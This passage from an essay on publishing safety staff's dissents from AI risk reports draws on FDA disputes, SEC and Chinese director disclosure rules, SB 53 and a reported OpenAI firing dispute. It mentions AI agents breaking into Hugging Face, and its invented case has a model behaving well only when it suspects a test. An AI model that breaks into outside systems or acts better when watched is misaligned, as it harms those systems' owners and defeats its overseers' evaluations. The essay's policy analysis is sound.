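Dissents also help people learn afterwards, because they record what people knew before the outcome could influence their memories. The Senate committee could check INR's reasons against the evidence available in 2002 instead of relying on people who later said they had always had doubts. A confidential record provides much of this benefit if the organisation preserves it and eventually lets investigators see it. Publishing the dissent lets more people look for the mistake, including people with no stake in the original decision. The minority opinions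 that European regulators print with their assessments also have this advantage.

An organisation can have an excellent record of an old dispute and still repeat it. In 2019 the FDA considered golodirsen, a Sarepta drug similar to eteplirsen. Unger again objected to relying on dystrophin levels, and there were also concerns about infections and kidney damage. The FDA at first refused approval, but Sarepta appealed. According to Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*, Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, granted the appeal but criticised the company for slow progress on the trial meant to confirm whether eteplirsen worked. The FDA approved the second drug on the same kind of evidence more than three years after publishing Unger's first dissent, still without the trial result that could have shown whether he had been right about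 the first.

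## Whether lessons from courts and agencies apply to AI companies

Ellis Unger was still working at the FDA three years after he appealed against his superior's decision. Safety staff at an AI company have less job security. Their employer also profits from the products they assess, controls what the public reads about them, and may face a lawsuit in which the staff's objections are evidence.

### Advisers whom executives can dismiss

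American federal judges vote on the cases they hear and have life tenure, so they can dissent without risking their jobs. A safety researcher usually advises an executive, who can reject the advice and fire the researcher. Asking employees to sign dissents may therefore seem reckless, and publishing those dissents as if the researchers had shared in the decision may seem misleading.

Dissent can inform the public even when the dissenter has no vote. NASA's safety chief could not stop the shuttle launch in 2006, but the public still learned from his objection what advice the administrator had rejected. Job security matters more than a vote, as a dispute at OpenAI shows.

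Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

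OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

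The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property.

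Wang's case concerned an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, that the company had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting and had failed to revoke it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter describes a chilling effect on the people who stayed. The three argued that if employees could now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to specify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was completing contracts with outside assessors.

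Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not shown its evidence and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts could also be largely true, since a company may dismiss people for real breaches of policy and their colleagues may still decide it is safer to avoid evaluators. The researchers were reporting their impressions of colleagues' fears, without anything like the NRC's staff surveys to show how many people felt that way.

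OpenAI's record of responding to warnings is mixed. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI later held back a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

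The dismissals are a good reason not to force anyone to sign a dissent, but a weaker reason to hide dissent from the public, since the employer would know who had objected anyway. A written rule allowing reviewers to publish a dissent of a set length by a set route might even help employees, who would no longer have to guess whether they are allowed to. But it would do little to stop managers from quietly passing over dissenters for promotion, or executives from choosing more agreeable people for the next review.

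### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 gives some of these employees legal protection, though lawmakers designed it for whistleblowers, not dissenters. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer of frontier AI may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers or a breach of the law's transparency rules to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but it doesn't have to be correct.

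Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

The law also makes it easier for employees to win in court. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. If Korbak sued and showed that his warnings about monitoring were protected and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence of the mishandling it has described only in general terms.

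The protection has large gaps. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that contractors and outside evaluators are not protected, and that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, but up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

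The list of recipients does not include the press, the public or evaluators such as METR. In the invented case, the reviewer who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% might be protected for telling the attorney general, but this section of the law would not protect them for publishing the same memo. A reviewer who only thought the risk should be rated "low" instead of "very low" would probably not be reporting a danger that the law covers.

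SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee who reasonably believes the company has done so can report it to the authorities. A company that wrote "all our reviewers agree" despite a recorded dissent would be taking a legal risk. If it wrote only that the risk was "very low", the statement would be harder to challenge. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

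Companies can also promise to let people speak. In 2024 OpenAI pledged not to enforce most agreements that stopped current and former employees from criticising it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). They can then object as individuals, but readers of a risk report may never see their objections.

### When the company decides what counts as dissent

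The majority on the US Supreme Court cannot stop a colleague from publishing a dissent. But a company controls its own risk reports, so one that wants a reassuring finding could publish mild dissents and leave out serious ones. Suppose staff dissent from eight of a company's 20 risk reports and it publishes only the two mildest dissents. Readers would think that staff had objected to 10% of the reports, when the true figure was 40%. They might be better off if the company published no dissents, because they would know they were reading only the company's side.

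This is a good argument against voluntary disclosure, and the remedy is to make disclosure mandatory. The United States has tried this for company directors who resign. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires listed companies to report a director's resignation within four business days. If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices", as PwC quotes the rule, the company must describe the circumstances. Before 2004, companies had to disclose the disagreement only if the director formally asked them to, according to New England Biz Law Update (2004).

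Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in 2006 to protest how the company had investigated boardroom leaks. Hewlett-Packard announced his resignation without giving the reason. The SEC (2007) charged it with failing to disclose that reason, and the company settled. An SEC official quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007) said that Hewlett-Packard had viewed the matter as a personal dispute between Perkins and the chairman. Executives at an AI company could easily view a safety reviewer's repeated objections as a personal dispute too.

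Companies hardly ever report such disagreements. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, examined 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives at large American companies between 2016 and 2024. The companies attributed four, about one in a thousand, to a disagreement. For example, when the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, Meta reported no disagreement, but journalists later described his frustration with its plans for the metaverse.

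The figure probably overstates how often disagreements go unreported. Many directors leave without a disagreement, and the count includes executives, whose disagreements the rule doesn't cover. But Eckstein and Granov give good reasons to think that many disputes do go unreported. Directors fear personal liability and a reputation as troublemakers, while companies fear lawsuits and a fall in their share price. In the few cases where a company did disclose a disagreement, the public had often heard about it already.

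The American rule applies only when someone leaves, and it relies on the company to say why. A rule for risk reports could avoid both weaknesses by letting reviewers file dissents while they stay in their jobs, and by requiring every report to state how many people dissented, even if nobody did.

### Directors who dissent in public

Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose which independent directors voted against a proposal or abstained, and why. Independent directors sit on the board but don't manage the company, and they often owe their seats to the managers or large shareholders they are supposed to supervise. In that respect, they are more like an AI company's safety staff than judges are.

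Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director had dissented. Dissent occurred at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and 92% of the disputed proposals still passed. After a dissent, press coverage rose sharply, regulators almost always investigated, and the company's share price fell by an average of about 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement. Some of that fall may have been a reaction to the proposals themselves.

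A 2% fall in the share price of a company worth $500 billion would wipe out $10 billion, which gives executives a strong motive to prevent dissent. They could also complain that investors would punish a company for disclosing dissent while sparing rivals that stayed silent. Applying the rule to every developer, as China did with its listed companies, would best answer that complaint. A lower share price also has a benefit, because people who buy after the announcement pay a price that takes the dispute into account.

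Dissent had mixed effects on the directors' careers. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of other directors, while 10.7% of dissenters and 7.1% of the others left before their term ended. But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had not dissented. The 11-point drop in the chance of keeping one seat was very roughly as large as this gain.

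Directors could serve at most two terms. First-term directors, who could still be reappointed, were less likely to dissent than second-term directors on the same board. The judicial trilemma would predict this, since directors' votes were public and someone else controlled their reappointment.

The market may not reward dissent. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese boards, found no long-run reward for vigilant directors, possibly because many companies prefer lax ones. An AI researcher also has more to lose than a director, who usually has a main job elsewhere. A dismissed researcher loses a salary and access to the models. Other AI companies might be glad to hire someone known for a well-argued dissent, or they might regard that person as a troublemaker.

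### Dissent as evidence in a lawsuit

If a model contributed to a disaster, the victims' lawyers could use a dissent that had predicted it to show that the company knew of the danger. The company's own lawyers might therefore advise reviewers to raise their worries by telephone or not at all. Judges don't face this risk, since the law generally protects them from lawsuits over their rulings.

Keeping a dissent private gives a company limited protection in an American lawsuit, because the victims can usually demand relevant internal documents, including unpublished memos, unless they count as confidential legal advice. Publishing a dissent mainly means they learn of it sooner. It also lets the company put its answer on record before anything goes wrong. A jury may think better of an executive who gave sensible reasons for rejecting a warning than of one who ignored it.

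The Chinese data suggest that dissent can protect the person who writes it. When regulators sanctioned a company, they penalised 43.9% of its independent directors, but Jiang and colleagues estimated that dissenting reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%. In the year after a dissent, however, the company's own chance of a sanction was about 11 percentage points above the usual 7%, partly because directors tend to dissent at companies already in trouble.

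Making reviewers personally liable for a bad report could backfire. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* reports that when China raised the penalties for directors who failed to detect false accounts, more directors resigned, especially at companies where misreporting was more likely. An AI company could similarly lose careful reviewers when it needed them.

Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by limiting how courts use published dissents. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though it allows its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for dissents would make companies less afraid to publish them. But it would deprive victims of evidence, which is hard to justify if a company ignored a clear warning.

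### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A reviewer's dissent about an AI system's safety may rest on a secret training method or a way to defeat a safeguard. Publishing those details could help a competitor or a terrorist, but without them readers may have little to judge, as with METR's redacted study of Anthropic's research speed.

A company can often publish a reviewer's argument without the dangerous details. Suppose a reviewer writes that a series of prompts got past a model's biological safeguards in 14 of 200 attempts. The company could remove the prompts and keep the rest. Readers would learn that the safeguards failed in 7% of those attempts, but not which prompts were used. Trade secrets are sometimes harder to separate from the argument, because the number itself may be what a competitor wants.

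A company should not decide alone what to redact from a dissent, since its staff may mistake an embarrassing fact for a dangerous one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research and a formal procedure for ruling on dangerous information. Navaie also checked ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, but it suggests that readers of a heavily redacted dissent can't count on another researcher to confirm it.

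Under SB 53, developers already give California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, and they could send the office unredacted dissents in the same way. If revealing even the subject of a dissent would be dangerous, the public report could state that a dissent existed and that someone independent had agreed it should be withheld.

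### A rule for an invented risk report

The rule and results below are invented for illustration. They continue the case of the five reviewers and the finding of "very low", which the company defines as a risk below 0.5%.

- Anyone who drafted or reviewed the report may dissent, including contractors.
- A dissent is due within five working days of the final draft, before executives decide whether to release the model. It can be up to 800 words long.
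- A redaction checker, whom the board appoints and who owns no shares in the company, must approve every cut.
- The executive who decides on the release must answer each argument in writing within another five working days, and say what evidence would change the decision.
- The company revisits the dispute 90 days after release, or sooner if the model gains new tools or causes a serious incident.

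The final draft circulates on Monday 1 March, and by the following Monday the reviewer who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% has filed a dissent. In nine of 60 tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it behaved well in all nine. It broke a safety rule in three of the other 51. The reviewer argues that the model may therefore behave worse in ordinary use than the overall results suggest.

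The company wants to cut the figures and a description of the clues that revealed the tests as tests. The checker restores the figures but lets the company remove the description, because future models might learn from it.

The executive replies that nine tests are too few. Even if recognising a test made no difference to its behaviour, a model that breaks the rule 5% of the time would have about a 63% chance of behaving well in all nine (0.95⁹). The executive releases the model but promises to run 600 more tests and reconsider the finding if the pattern continues.

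After 90 days, the model has broken the rule in none of the 90 tests it recognised and in 30 of the other 510. If recognition made no difference, 90 clean results would happen only about 1% of the time (0.95⁹⁰). The reviewers reconsider their estimates, the median rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, and the company changes its finding to "low". The new results support the reviewer's argument, though they don't show that 5% was the right estimate. The argument would have looked much weaker if the model had broken the rule in four or five of the tests it recognised.

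Advocates of each position would keep the deadlines but change what happens to the text.

| Part of the rule | One voice | Signed dissents | Limited disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may dissent | The same people, but only inside the company | The same people, under their own names | The same people; a colleague may file for someone who wants to stay anonymous |
| Length | 800 words for the board; at most a paragraph in the common text | 800 words, published in full apart from approved cuts | 800 words for an overseer; a shorter public version that the dissenter approves |
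| Redactions | The checker reviews cuts to the common text | The checker reviews cuts to the dissent | The checker also removes clues to the author's identity |
| Executive's reply | Goes to the dissenter and the board | Appears beside the dissent | Goes to the overseer in full; a public version omits the dissenter's name |
| Revisiting | The board reviews the dispute; the public sees any new finding | The company publishes the result, and the dissenter may respond | The overseer reviews the dispute, and the company publishes the result |

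Under the strictest form of one voice, the public would read "very low" in March and "low" in June, without learning that a reviewer had predicted the problem. A common text that gave the range of estimates would tell them more. A signed dissent would let them follow the whole argument and know whose judgment to take more seriously next time, but it would also attach the reviewer's name to a warning that might have turned out to be wrong. Limited disclosure would give the public the figures and the argument, though the other four reviewers could probably guess who had dissented.

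Any of these versions would need some protection against retaliation. For example, if the company dismissed a reviewer within a year of their dissent, it might have to give them written reasons and let someone outside management examine the evidence. The company could still dismiss a reviewer when the dismissal was justified. In the OpenAI dispute, this would have let both sides test their claims without publishing confidential information.

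A company that wrote the rule for itself could ignore it. California's SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the rule were part of that framework, breaking it would probably be illegal, and employees could report the breach to the authorities. The company could still remove the rule, but it would have to publish a justification for any material change.
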